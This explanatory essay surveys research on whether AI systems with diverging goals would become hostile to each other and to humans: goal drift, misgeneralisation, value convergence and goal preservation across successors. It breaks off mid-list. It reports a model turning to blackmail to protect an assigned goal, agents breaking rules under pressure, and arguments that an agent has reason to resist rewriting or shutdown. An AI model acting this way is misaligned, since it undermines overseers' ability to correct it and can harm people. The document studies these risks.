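# Whether AI systems with diverging goals would become hostile to each other and to humans

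## What divergence, indifference and hostility mean

AI safety is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of the field's work concerns whether a single system does what its developers intended. Having many systems raises other problems, because their goals can diverge. Companies and governments build them for different purposes, training can instil a goal that nobody chose, and AI systems now help to build their successors, so a small change in goals could carry over and grow. The systems might then ignore one another, fight, or settle into some arrangement, and humans would be living alongside them in every case.

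AI systems can have different goals without being enemies. Having different goals, having conflicting interests, fighting, and being hostile are four separate conditions, and a pair of systems can meet some of them without meeting the others.

### Goals and lineages

Researchers who attribute a goal to an AI system are mostly predicting its behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) critiques a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is directed toward a goal to the extent that assuming it optimises for that goal predicts its decisions well. The stock example is a mouse in a maze with cheese at one end. Assuming that the mouse is after the cheese predicts its movements well if it keeps turning toward the cheese, but is useless if it wanders at random. The definition doesn't require consciousness or feeling, so "the system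 wants more computing power" can be shorthand for a claim about what the system will do.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this yields an objective measure. They imagine a mouse whose target is a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it runs, so random wandering looks the same as perfect pursuit. The same run through a maze also fits many goals, such as getting this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that staves off hunger. A second mouse makes goals much harder to infer, since each mouse's best move now depends on the other's. A mouse that heads away from the cheese may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Some researchers instead look for goals inside a system by training classifiers on its internal activity, but they too have to decide what distinguishes one goal from another. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score for goal-directedness only measures how well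 a formal model fits the system.

We can accept most of this and still use the word. A decent model of two systems' behaviour is enough to predict whether they will compete for a data centre. The difficulty is more serious for finer questions, such as whether a system does harm as an end in itself or as a means to something else, because both motives can produce the same behaviour for a long time.

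A final goal, or objective, is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines a system whose only final goal is to calculate decimal places of pi. Acquiring processors becomes an instrumental goal for this system because more processors yield more digits. Survival can be an instrumental goal too. Humans usually value survival for its own sake, but even a software agent that doesn't has a better chance of producing digits next year if it is still running. Bostrom generalises from examples like these to the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals.

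Instrumental reasons can also hide a final goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with a misaligned objective may look competent and helpful because helpful behaviour is useful to it. Two systems with different final goals could therefore act alike as long as the same behaviour serves both goals.

A lineage is an AI system together with the successors that it produces or that its developers build from it. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) uses the word for the checkpoints (saved versions), fine-tunes (versions with extra training) and successors of one model series. A lineage can branch, as when two companies start from the same published model and train it toward different ends. Divergence means that final goals grow apart, either between lineages or between branches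 of one lineage. A change in final goals that nobody intended is called goal drift, and it can happen during a single long task as well as from one generation to the next. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, which gives it a reason for goal preservation, the effort to keep those goals in itself and its successors.

### Four cases

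A conflict of interest exists when one party can get more of what it wants only if another gets less. Two systems can have different goals without such a conflict. For example, one system might sort old telescope images on a university's computers while another opens and closes irrigation valves on a farm. Their goals have nothing in common, but neither uses anything the other needs, so each can do as well as possible whatever the other does.

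Suppose a system that designs proteins and a system that searches for mathematical proofs share a cluster of 100 processors. Neither gives any weight to the other's subject. But a processor working on proteins is not available for proofs, so if both systems could always use more processors, any gain for one is a loss for the other. Their goals are no further apart than those of the telescope system and the farm system, but they conflict because both systems need the same processors.

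Next, take two exact copies of one program, each with the goal "control this machine myself". The code is identical to the last character, and so is the sentence that states the goal. The copies clash anyway, because "myself" picks out a different program in each. Write *x*<sub>A</sub> and *x*<sub>B</sub> for the shares of the machine that copies A and B control. Copy A's goal assigns an outcome the value *u*<sub>A</sub> = *x*<sub>A</sub>, and copy B's goal assigns it *u*<sub>B</sub> = *x*<sub>B</sub>. If the two of them hold the whole machine, *x*<sub>A</sub> + *x*<sub>B</sub> = 1, and whatever one copy gains the other loses. (There is an old joke in which Francis I of France boasts of his perfect agreement with the Emperor Charles V: both of them want Milan.)

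If the same two copies both have the goal "someone proves this theorem", they are no longer rivals. A proof counts the same whoever finds it, so *u*<sub>A</sub> = *u*<sub>B</sub> in every outcome. If there is only one machine, the slower copy has a reason to give it to the faster one.

A goal is self-regarding if it refers to the agent that has it, like the goal of controlling a machine oneself. A goal is impartial if it ranks outcomes in the same way whichever agent has it, like the goal that someone proves a theorem. An impartial goal need not be fair or kind, and maximising the number of paperclips in the universe is one example. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, using a prize as its example. Two agents who both want a prize that only one can win have symmetric but not identical objectives, while teammates who win together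 or not at all have identical objectives.

So goals can diverge without a conflict of interest, as the telescope and the farm show, and the two copies show that a conflict can arise without divergence. The copies' goals do differ in one sense, since they rank the same outcomes in opposite order, and in that sense a conflict of interest always needs some difference in preferences. But copying alone produced this difference, without any goal drifting or any developer writing two different goals. A developer who checks that every copy runs on the same instructions has therefore not ruled out rivalry among them.

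It is unclear what the "self" in a self-regarding goal includes when the system is software. Hao and Ho trained variants of five open-weight models (models whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, anyone can download). Each variant was trained on 1,200 short exchanges about what "I" refers to. Depending on the variant, "I" meant the model's weights, the running process, the model family, the objective or the preferences. The exchanges contained no wishes or plans. Before this training, fewer than 1% of the models' responses counted an identical deployment elsewhere as the model itself. After it, the share was 70% for variants that identified with their weights, 80% for those that identified with their objective, and zero for those that identified with the running process.

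What a model identified with affected what it was ready to give up. Hao and Ho described a plan to shut down the current deployment and hand its work to an identical one. The base models approved the plan in 47% of decisions, and the variants that identified with their objective approved it in 95%. The models were choosing among labelled options in short written scenarios, and the copies did not have to compete for anything. Still, the results make it plausible that whether two copies treat each other as rivals depends partly on what each counts as itself.

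### Conflict, hostility and indifference

Authors use the word "conflict" for different things. In *Theories of Conflict*, the peace researcher Johan Galtung says actors are in conflict as soon as they pursue incompatible goals, as when two people are in love with the same monogamous third person. Galtung and Tschudi (2001) write in *Crafting Peace*, "Conflict is ubiquitous, violence is not." In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, a piece about artificial general intelligence, Clifton instead defines a conflict as costly if there is another outcome that all the agents involved would have preferred.

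Open conflict consists of acts that damage another party or seize what it holds, and that cause losses a settlement would have avoided. If the protein system and the proof system split their 100 processors evenly, they have a conflict of interest but no open conflict. Open conflict would begin if they started deleting each other's jobs. Bargaining theory addresses why rivals would ever fight when some division exists that all of them prefer to fighting.

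Hostility is a disposition to harm another party, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Suppose system A values an outcome at *x*<sub>A</sub> + *w*·*x*<sub>B</sub>, where *x*<sub>A</sub> and *x*<sub>B</sub> are the hours of computing that A and B get, and *w* is the weight that A gives to B's hours. If *w* = 0, A is indifferent to B, meaning that it gives no weight, for or against, to what happens to B. If *w* is negative, A is hostile to B as an end. Now suppose A can give up one hour of its own to destroy ten of B's. At *w* = 0, A would lose an hour and gain nothing, so it leaves B alone. At *w* = −0.2, A values the damage to B at 2 and its own lost hour at only 1, so it attacks.

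If *w* is 0 again but the sabotage also frees five hours for A to use, the indifferent system attacks too, for a net gain of four hours. This is hostility as a means, and it requires no ill will. Indifference is a fact about what A values, and it protects B only as long as harming B gives A no net gain.

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton use "spite" for hostility as an end in itself, meaning an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. This includes vengefulness, but not punishing a wrongdoer for instrumental reasons such as deterring others. Both look like retaliation, and they say that good tests for telling them apart still need work. A spiteful agent minds a fight less than other agents do, because damaging its opponent is part of what it wants. In the extreme case, where an agent only wants to minimise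 another's success, there is no settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Clifton considers this extreme quite unlikely.

Hostility as a means is easier to find. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) cites a test in which a model assigned the goal of "serving American interests" resorts to blackmail to protect that goal. The plan depends on the threat of harm, since the blackmail would fail if the victim had nothing to fear from exposure.

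By contrast, a system causes harm through indifference if it draws so much power for its calculations that a nearby hospital goes dark. The hospital's loss doesn't help the system, which would run the same calculations if the hospital had its own generator. A slightly cheaper source of power would end this harm, and removing the payoff would end the blackmail, but neither remedy does much against spite. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even catastrophic harm requires neither hostility nor consciousness, and that asking whether AI will "hate humanity" offers little guidance about which mechanisms to investigate.

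### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, classify failures in groups of AI agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how the agents' objectives relate. In miscoordination, agents fail to cooperate even though they have the same objective. In conflict, agents whose objectives differ but partly overlap fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when people don't want them to, as when firms that should compete on price cooperate instead.

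Their driving experiment shows that AI systems can fail badly at coordinating even without a conflict of interest. They fine-tuned one GPT-3.5 model, an old and fairly weak language model, on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The two fine-tuned models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to prevent many of these failures, but not to prevent conflict and collusion, which more capable systems could make worse.

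They use "conflict" for any outcome, among agents whose objectives partly overlap, in which at least one agent could be made better off without making any other worse off. This includes cases without open conflict, such as a fishery that every boat overfishes. It does not cover agents with completely opposed objectives, because one can gain only if the other loses.

AI systems that are not in conflict with each other can still harm people by colluding. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite research in which adoption raised margins by 28%, at drivers' expense, in markets with two competing stations, and they read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude.

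### From divergence to harm

Several things must happen in turn for divergence among AI systems to end in open conflict that harms humans. The systems must come to have different final goals. Those differences must survive retraining, correction and the creation of successor systems. The systems' different goals must make them need the same scarce resources. They must then fight, even though a settlement would have left all of them better off. Finally, the fight must reach humans, whether as participants, bystanders or owners of what the systems are fighting over. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each link in similar chains ending in human extinction needs its own argument, and that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole chain.

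Breaking one link stops this route to harm but leaves others open. Copies with self-regarding goals can become rivals even if their goals haven't diverged, colluding systems can cause harm by cooperating, and an indifferent system can cut off a hospital's power even when it has no rival.

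## How AI systems come to have different goals

AI systems can come to have different goals before any of them has helped to build a successor. Their owners give them different instructions, and their developers train them differently. Training can also instil a goal that nobody intended, and a system can drift away from its goal during a long task. An instruction is text that the model reads, so its influence can end when someone deletes it, but training changes the weights that the model uses in every later conversation.

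### Instructions and training

The operator of a language model usually states the model's task in a system prompt, which the model reads before any user message. Two investment firms can rent the same model and give it different tasks, such as maximising profits or minimising the emissions of the companies it invests in. The two agents will buy different shares even though their weights are identical. If the firms swapped prompts, the agents would presumably swap goals too.

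A new prompt doesn't always change a model's goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage a simulated fund for 15 steps with profit as the goal, then edited the system prompt to ask for low emissions. Throughout, the models received news and stakeholder messages opposing their current goal. GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and the standard version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. Their context (the text a model reads when choosing its next step) still contained a long record of their own profit-seeking, which apparently outweighed the new instruction. A version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before acting did much better.

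Models also differ in whose instructions they follow. When Menon and colleagues put one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user's message, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. The Gemini 2.5 Flash models and the standard Sonnet 4.5 mostly did what the user asked. So agents given the same two instructions pursued opposite goals, presumably because their developers had trained them differently.

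Developers aim for somewhat different characters, but their written specifications also leave a lot open. A developer can specify that a model should be helpful and avoid harm without specifying which takes priority in a given case, and training then settles it one way or another. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compared twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values. Model families had systematically different priorities even when their training objectives were similar. In the scenarios where the models disagreed most, they violated their specifications 5 to 13 times as often, which fits the idea that much of the disagreement arises where the specifications are vague or contradict themselves.

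Successive models from one developer can differ as well. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page reports that Claude Opus 4.6 leans toward deference and brevity in the values it expresses, while Opus 4.7 leans toward caution and depth. *The Economist* gave 25 models the World Values Survey, a questionnaire social scientists use to compare countries. According to Tunguz (2026), an investor who summarised the results, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 gave very similar answers, while R1 and DeepSeek's own V4 Flash had little in common. Questionnaire answers are weak evidence about goals, but these give no reason to assume that models from one company share their values.

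### Goals that generalise wrongly

Training can also produce a goal that neither the developer nor the operator chose. For example, an agent might be rewarded for reaching a red cross in a maze. If every training maze contains a red cross and nothing else, the goals "go to the red cross", "go to anything red" and "go to any cross" all earn the same reward. The difference shows only after training, when the agent encounters a red ring and a blue cross.

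Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent does well in training but competently pursues an unintended goal in unfamiliar situations. Langosco and colleagues distinguished this in 2022 from capability misgeneralisation, in which an agent fails because it is bad at reaching its target, according to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Goal misgeneralisation is more likely to produce a rival to others, because the agent keeps its skills and applies them to the wrong goal.

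Brown and Young (2026) ran the maze experiment on a large scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes, earning 1 point for reaching the goal object and losing 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. The goal objects came in three colours and four shapes, and Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different red or black object, which brought the total to 108 agents. To test the agents, they put each one in mazes with two objects and recorded which object it reached first. The test objects included a colour and two shapes that no agent had seen as a goal, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and they did 100 runs for each pair.

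An agent with no stable preferences would choose erratically here, since its training never involved a choice between two rewarded objects. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score *s* and modelled the probability that an agent picks A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

When two options have equal scores, the agent has a 50% chance of choosing either one, and a lead of one point raises the chance of choosing the higher-scored option to about 73%. If an agent tended to pick A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores could describe its choices. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents had acquired fairly coherent preferences about situations that their training did not cover.

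The agents' preferences depended more on shape than on colour, and goals from the first round of training persisted after the second. The order of training also affected their preferences. Suppose one agent trains on a red cross and then on a red ring, while another trains on the same objects in the opposite order. When the first agent starts on rings, it already values red, which is enough to earn the reward, so it learns to value rings only weakly. The second agent learns only a weak preference for crosses, for the same reason. Brown and Young found this kind of effect whenever the two goals shared a feature. Two developers who used the same tasks and rewards in a different order could therefore get agents with different preferences.

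The experiments used small image-processing networks in toy mazes. Large language models may behave differently, although they too go through several rounds of training with different aims. Brown and Young could predict an agent's preferences from its training history fairly well by simulating how a few variables change during training. If a similar method worked for large models, developers could catch many unintended goals before deployment.

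### Drift during a long task

An agent can drift from a goal that it understood perfectly well. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put models in charge of a fictional firm's portfolio. In each step, one quarter of trading, the agent reads the new prices and uses software tools to buy and sell shares. The system prompt tells it either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions, and the available shares fall into two groups, so that no purchase serves both goals.

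An agent with the emissions goal then comes under pressure. It gets emails from unhappy stakeholders, reads about competitors who earn more, and has to deal with technical questions on unrelated topics. Once it starts to drift, it also sees news that praises the fund's strategy. None of these messages contains an order to change its goal. Arike and colleagues measured drift by comparing each run with a baseline run without pressure. If the agent put 80% of its budget into shares that fit its goal in the baseline run and 60% in the run with pressure, its drift score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

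They tested four models from 2024, with 20 random variations of each set-up. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, scores ran from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents with the emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents with the profit goal. Agents drifted in both directions, so the models weren't just reverting to one favourite goal. Adding a few sentences that called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every case.

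In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit as a step toward its real goal of cutting emissions, then switch back. This is relevant to the worry that an instrumental goal could become a final one. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch, even when the profit phase had lasted 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Agents were more likely to keep their old profit-making shares than to buy new ones of the wrong kind.

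To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the system prompt couldn't be the main cause. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced all its replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of meaningless replies, which suggests that the agents were copying patterns in their own past behaviour. Most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. If they are right, these agents had formed a habit rather than adopted profit as a final goal.

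Newer models do much better. Menon and colleagues gave the same trading task, with profit as the goal, to models from 2025 and scored drift at each step *t* as

GD<sub>*t*</sub> = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*S*<sub>*t*</sub> − *M*<sub>*t*</sub>) / *B*<sub>*t*</sub>,

where *S* is the money in shares that fit the system prompt's goal, *M* is the money in shares that don't, and *B* is the total budget. A fund with 70 of its 100 million dollars in the right shares and 30 million in the wrong ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. Selling the wrong shares and buying right ones brings the score back to 0, and full drift scores 1. (A fund that holds only cash scores 0.5, so a middling score can come from inaction as well as from a mixed portfolio.) Over 30 steps under pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o mini stayed at zero, apart from small fluctuations.

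Most of the newer models were less steady when they took over another model's work. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 steps, in which it drifted, and then gave its whole record to a newer model for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, generally increased the drift. Models that reason before acting resisted it better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to zero drift. In a version where GPT-4o mini had first spent 32 steps on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did. Most of the others identified which goal now applied and invested new money accordingly, but they didn't sell what they had inherited.

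The effect depends a good deal on the task. Menon and colleagues also had models sort the queue in a simulated emergency room. The models were told to put insured patients first, while staff messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. Nearly all the newer models recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift here, which meant they went back to ranking patients by insurance. Drift scores measure how closely a model follows its instructions, not whether its behavior is ethical.

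Companies increasingly have AI agents continue each other's work, and an agent can inherit its predecessor's drift from the original goal. This inherited drift could lead two copies of one model to pursue different goals because one took over a well-organized project and the other a disorganized one. The difference would be in their context, so a fresh start would remove it unless records of the work were used to train a successor model.

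Current agents seem to keep pursuing ordinary goals over long runs. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) had agents build browser games in runs that lasted hours and took around a thousand model calls. Software compressed the agents' context several times, but between 96% and 100% of their work over full runs still served the assigned goal. On large tasks, the share of work by OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol that followed its own initial plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run, while its goal retention stayed at 100%. Nearly all the departures from the plan served the goal, often because someone had approved additions after the agent wrote the plan, so measuring drift against the plan would have counted sensible adaptation as drift.

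Following a game brief is an easier test than managing a fund whose investors keep arguing with the manager, and some long runs still go wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, warns that compressing an agent's context can silently erase constraints. It also describes Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Every model has some runs that end in a "meltdown" loop from which it rarely recovers. A model in such a loop has broken down rather than adopted a new goal, and it is unlikely to outcompete other AI systems or humans.

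### Instructions against learned values

In the trading experiments, an instruction conflicted with outside pressure. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) added a third factor, the values a model has picked up in training. They asked coding agents to complete 12 programming tasks in a row under a written rule that favoured one value over another. One rule required the agents to pass on user data without anonymising it, for the sake of usefulness, and the opposite rule required them to anonymise everything. Other pairs of rules set security against convenience or speed. In some runs, the code contained arguments against the rule, in comments that ranged from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice that auditors had found a critical privacy problem.

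Each pair of values gives four experiments, since either value can be the rule and the contrary comments can be present or absent. Saebo and colleagues ran each experiment ten times with each of three models. If the comments alone caused the violations, agents should break both rules of a pair about equally often, but if the agents hold one value more strongly, they should break the rule that opposes it more often.

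When usefulness was set against privacy, GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 followed the second pattern, drifting strongly toward privacy under pressure but hardly at all away from it. GPT-5 mini never broke its rule without the comments but almost always did with them. When speed was set against security, GPT-5 mini obeyed the rule for speed at first but was breaking it in every run by the ninth task, while Haiku 4.5 barely changed.

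The third model, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, went the other way on privacy. It was told to anonymise user data, but after seeing comments that this would reduce accuracy, it began to pass on the raw records and openly said so in its messages. The three agents had the same files, rules and comments and differed only in the model, so the divergence seems to come from training and to appear only under pressure. An operator who had checked all three for obedience on the first task could have missed it.

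Saebo and colleagues detected violations by searching the code for fixed patterns. When they had another model look for deliberate violations, it didn't confirm some of the ones found in runs without pressure, so those may have been mistakes. The codebases were also small and the rules somewhat contrived. Every pair of values included one related to safety, so agents may not be as stubborn about other values, such as readable code.

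### Are models' values becoming more alike?

Some evidence also points toward convergence. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from "You receive a pet parrot" to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. For each pair, the researchers asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first, the researchers presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

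They then turned the choices into utilities, numbers that say how much a model prefers each outcome. Their method, a Thurstonian model, gives each outcome an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*<sub>*x*</sub> − *μ*<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>*x*</sub>² + *σ*<sub>*y*</sub>²) ),

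where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With averages of 1.5 and 0.5 and a variance of 0.5 each, the model should pick *x* in about 84% of trials. This description fitted larger models better than smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*.

Each model now has a list of utilities, and cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. The calculation multiplies the two models' utilities for each outcome, adds up the products, and divides the total by the length of each list (the square root of its sum of squares). Suppose there are only three outcomes, and one model's utilities are (1, 0, −1) while another's are (1, −1, 0). The products add up to 1 and each list has length √2, so the similarity is 1/2. These models agree on the best outcome but disagree about the order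 of the other two. Identical lists would score 1, and exactly opposite lists would score −1.

Mazeika and colleagues found that, across model families, similarity rose substantially with capability, as measured by a standard multiple-choice exam. They suspect the cause is pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which models from different companies learn from much of the same text. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) lends this some indirect support. It found that open-weight models' internal representations of sentences are very similar in their broad layout, but less similar in which sentences are close neighbours.

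Later measurements are consistent with models agreeing broadly but differing in specifics. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) had six models rewrite their own system prompts from scratch, across 54 runs. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six. But the two Claude models declared themselves finished in every run, while GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs and once went through 101 versions. Stroganov notes that the study measures the content of the prompts rather than the models' behavior.

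Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), in *AI Values Dashboard*, applied the method of paired choices to newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The Center for AI Safety's dashboard ranks people, companies and countries by questions such as whose growing influence a model would favour. Phan and colleagues report clear differences in whom AI systems favour and trust. This finding concerns which names rank highest, not how closely the models agree with one another.

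Models that agreed perfectly on such a list could still conflict, because some of the outcomes in *Utility Engineering* refer to "you", which means a different system for each model. The paper found, for instance, that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If other models came to value their own wellbeing in the same way, both the similarity score and the potential for rivalry would rise.

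The choices are also less stable than a single list suggests. When a model is asked "Which would you prefer?" with no surrounding task, it is unclear whether it is picking the better piece of news or deciding what should happen. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the exercise with five models and 50 outcomes, but embedded the questions in tasks such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The rankings were broadly similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 (1 would mean identical rankings), but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

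The sizes of the preferences changed even more between contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another. Human life and the model's self-preservation were among the least stable topics, which is a problem because the most alarming conclusions from this kind of research are about those topics. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one human death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. When it was writing a video script, it did so for two regions, and in the other three contexts it did so for none.

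Mazeika and colleagues probably did find real convergence on stark choices, such as whether to cure Alzheimer's disease or have a nuclear war, where nearly every model prefers the cure. Finer trade-offs vary with the context even within one model, and those are the ones that would matter if two systems had to divide something between them.

### From stated preferences to final goals

A final goal should affect what a system does, not only which option it picks when asked to choose. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first had each model make paired choices, which gave coherent rankings that predicted 94% of held-back choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. The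 model had ranked that outcome near the top in some cases and near the bottom in others. Other models judged the work without knowing how the model had ranked the outcome.

When the models worked for an outcome they favoured, their work won 51.2% of the comparisons, no better than chance. Urging them to try harder produced the better piece 76.8% of the time, so they had room to improve. *Do LLMs have desires*, a post about the same experiments, notes that preferences were "generally pretty similar across models", which supports the convergence finding, but argues that these preferences don't work as desires. One commenter suspected that the models could tell the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes in the same prompts did make the models' work worse.

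Inferring a model's final goals from a list of its choices is a serious problem, but those choices can still predict some of its behaviour. *LitmusValues* (Chiu, 2026) inferred models' priorities from their choices in dilemmas about AI risk, and found that these priorities predicted risky behaviour on a separate test. Coding agents have also acted on a concern for privacy while working on code, even when this went against their instructions. A preference can apparently steer a model when it faces a direct choice between two actions and still fail to make it work harder for a reward.

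None of these experiments establishes what a language model pursues for its own sake. Arike and colleagues state that they studied goals given in a prompt, not goals learned in training. The maze experiments come closest, because the agent's preferences are in its weights rather than in a prompt, but maze agents are very simple.

Much of the evidence also fits the more mundane hypothesis that a model's most basic aim, if it has one, is to do what the people it is dealing with seem to want. Such a model would adopt whatever goal its operator wrote down. It would give way to persistent emails from stakeholders, and Arike and colleagues found that pressure worked best when it appealed to the agent's wish to be helpful, harmless or honest. It would rank outcomes differently for a school essay and a video script. Its behaviour could vary enormously between deployments without any change in its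 final goal.

This would be only partly reassuring, because the goal "do what my user wants" depends on who the user is. If two firms bidding for the same contract each use a copy of such a model, each copy's goal will be for its own firm to win.

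## Whether goals last across generations, and which lineages spread

A new prompt or further training can erase many of the differences between today's AI systems. Divergence builds up over generations only if systems pass their goals on to their successors, and a goal has lasting influence only if the lineages that carry it keep getting computing power.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

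Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to preserve its goals because it judges any change to itself by its current goals, the only ones it has. Suppose an engineer offers to rewrite Bostrom's pi-calculating system so that it searches for proofs instead. The rewritten system might be brilliant at proofs, but the present system's only goal is to calculate digits. If it expects to produce a billion digits next year with its goal intact and none after the rewrite, it has a reason to refuse.

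The same reasoning is more familiar when applied to survival. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 that AIs will have "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless someone designs them otherwise.

Other considerations can outweigh an agent's reason to keep its goal. For example, the pi system should let the engineer rewrite its goal if the engineer promised to calculate two billion digits on another machine in return. The argument also applies only to an agent that plans ahead and has a fairly stable goal. A language model that ranks outcomes one way in a school essay and another way in a video script may not have much of a stable goal to preserve.

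Self-regarding goals are hard to pass on, because a copy that inherits one can become a rival. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) raises this problem for copies of a human brain, each of which would pursue its own happiness. A system that wants to be the one controlling a machine would have to either give its successor a different goal, such as helping the original system control the machine, or count the successor as itself.

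### The successor problem

An exact copy keeps the original's goal but is no more capable. To produce a better successor, an AI has to train or design a new system and make it pursue the right goal, which is the alignment problem that human developers haven't solved. Training by reward could mislead the AI just as it misleads people. For instance, the order of training affected the maze agents' preferences, and it would have done so whether a person or a program had chosen that order.

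Small failure rates add up over many generations. Suppose each handover has a 99% chance of preserving the goal, failures are independent, and nobody corrects them. The goal then has a 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, chance of surviving 100 handovers. If each handover is 99.99% reliable, that chance rises to about 99%.

An AI developer would have some advantages, since it could run thousands of copies of a new system through simulated emergencies and perhaps inspect their internal computations. Finnveden and colleagues expect such tests to work well when the testers are at least as capable as the system under test, because such testers can spot any clue that would reveal the test. But a successor is usually meant to be more capable, so they suggest making each new system only slightly stronger than its testers and having several testers check each of its decisions.

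Testers would still be unable to produce some inputs. For example, a system could behave perfectly until it sees the factors of a certain enormous number, which no tester could find but the system could quickly verify. Finnveden and colleagues propose closer supervision whenever a system receives an unprecedented input, along with tools for reading its intentions directly, though they are unsure how readable future systems will be.

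An AI that can't check a successor well enough has a reason not to build one. How risky it is to wait depends partly on whether its rivals are waiting too.

### Whether goals can be locked in

Despite these difficulties, Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could make it feasible to keep some goals fixed for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. An institution run by such systems could store its values in great detail. It could even store them as whole digital minds, which it could restart and consult about new dilemmas.

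Storing the values accurately is the easiest part. Suppose each stored copy of a bit has a 1% chance of flipping. If the institution keeps three copies and goes with the majority, the chance of a wrong answer falls to about 0.03%, and with five copies it falls to about 0.001%. These figures assume that errors are independent. A single earthquake could destroy all five copies if they were stored together, so the institution would keep them in many places.

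Storing goals perfectly doesn't prevent them from drifting, however, because a system that acts in the world has to learn. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and if an AI's goals are like that, learning new facts could shift them. Goals also depend on concepts. An AI with the goal of preserving democracy could keep the wording of that goal intact for a thousand years while its concept of democracy became unrecognizable.

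Finnveden and colleagues offer several defences against this kind of drift:

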